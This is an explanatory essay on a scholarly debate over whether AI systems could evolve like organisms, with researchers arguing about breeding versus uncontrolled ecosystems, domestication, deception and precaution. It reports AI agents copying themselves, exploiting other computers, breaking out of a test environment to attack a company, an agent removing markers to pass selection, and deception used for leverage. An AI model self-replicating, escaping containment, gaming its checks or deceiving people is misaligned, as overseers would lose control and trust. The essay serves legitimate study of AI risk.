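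Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could be dangerous in an ecosystem without superhuman intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. AI and people use some of the same resources, so an AI that replicated efficiently could eventually take resources that people need to survive.

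According to the press release, AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms, because they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Lo and Zhao's results support this reasoning, provided that learning works well enough, but they don't show that AI is about to escape human control, which is the main point in dispute.

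In *The Selfish Machine*, a response to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue against a simple evolutionary case for AI danger. They accept that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, but argue that competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI, because developers select systems for traits they want, which can include obedience.

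Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction humans control. Dog breeders, for example, usually keep dogs that attack people from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because many choose their own mates.

The philosophers also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. The two sides disagree more about how close such uncontrolled evolution is and how well control by developers works.

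### Whether breeders can keep control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour and milk, which don't help the animals escape. Developers, they argue, select AI for intelligence, the advantage people rely on to stay in control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

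Chess programs are a weak counterexample, because being good at chess doesn't help a program copy itself or deceive its owner. Programming and persuasion are more relevant skills. Boudry is right that being able to escape is different from trying to, but selecting for general intelligence could still make a system harder to control if it did try.

Another disagreement is about models whose weights are public. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the market for these models resembles an ecosystem, because many users and companies copy and modify them for their own purposes. A company might select for obedience, but a website might then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might favour those good at attacking computers.

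Boudry sees this as breeding by many people. He compares it to medieval farmers, who developed crops without a central plan, and dog owners, who bred for very different traits. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. He accepts that some breeders will do harm, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive, but he blames the people rather than blind evolution.

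The distinction affects who could stop the harm. If criminals breed an AI for hacking, the police might stop it by arresting them and seizing their computers, but arrests won't be enough if the AI can obtain computers and reproduce by itself. People can lose control gradually, though, and a system bred to avoid detection might be better at surviving without its breeder.

*PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's argument as a commentary, along with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stand by their claim that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, developers will have to judge it by its behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

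Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk. He points out that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But breeders usually found out fairly soon if a dog was aggressive, and one dog could do only limited damage. A developer might copy an AI thousands of times before its first serious failure.

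Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem because its agents keep modifying themselves. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He seems right, but the agent that removed the markers shows that breeders who control reproduction can still select a trait they don't want.

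They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks AI models mostly imitate deceptive people in their training data. The behaviour would count as deception in the evolutionary sense only if it were heritable and helped the models leave more successors, whereas developers try to remove it from later versions. Müller and colleagues answer that AI could use deception to gain leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Its origin may not matter much for the immediate danger, and Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. The origin matters more for predicting whether deception will become common, because developers can select against it only when they detect it.

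### How close AI is to uncontrolled evolution

As evidence that the threat is near, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't come from evolution, but think it could allow an ecosystem to develop.

Hintze's results make that step look harder. An escaped model that only made exact copies of itself wouldn't evolve. Fine-tuning the copies might change that, but he didn't test it. He also thinks a current large model would need so much computing power that people would easily notice it spreading. Small models need less computing power and are easier to overlook, and he warns that someone could already breed one to exploit a security weakness.

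A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argues that a recent incident shows the line between domesticated and feral AI breaking down. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious loss of control, but the comment describes no inherited differences between the agents, which they would need in order to evolve.

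Boudry expects selfish drives to evolve slowly, citing thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions of rounds in the other. The time this would take depends on the system. At 42 seconds per generation, Hintze's game-playing models could go through a million generations in about 16 months. At two days per generation, models taught like the child of Qwen3-0.6B would need almost 5,500 years. These figures are not forecasts, because inherited learning could greatly reduce the number of generations required.

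AI that escaped would also start with traits its developers had selected. A reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms notes that feral dogs still resemble the pets they descend from and are more likely to lick people than bite them. In Lo and Zhao's earlier simulation, helpful AI behaviour faded slowly after people lost control. Both examples suggest that dangerous traits might take time to spread, but there would be no such delay if a model already behaved badly when it escaped.

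### If people lost control of reproduction

Both sides think evolving AI would be hard to eliminate. Antibiotics leave resistant bacteria alive to multiply, and an incomplete attempt to delete AI systems could similarly leave the ones that are best at hiding.

Boudry nevertheless expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have been around for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and security experts could use obedient AI to find feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

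Parasites are a good comparison as long as AI depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, because an AI that destroyed its human hosts would also destroy itself. But modern humans didn't depend on Neanderthals and could go on living in Europe without them. If AI could build and maintain its own hardware, it would be more like a competitor than a parasite, and Boudry's examples would be less reassuring.

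He acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but regards this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. Feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This competition could help people a great deal if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay obedient, but both conditions depend on the developers' control, which is in dispute.

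Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm when it keeps people from using a beneficial technology. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution because people burned fossil fuels instead.

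They agree more about how to handle AI that can replicate itself. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A regulator would still have to decide which systems such rules cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say it needs measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. Hintze's experiments suggest measuring whether a system's copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
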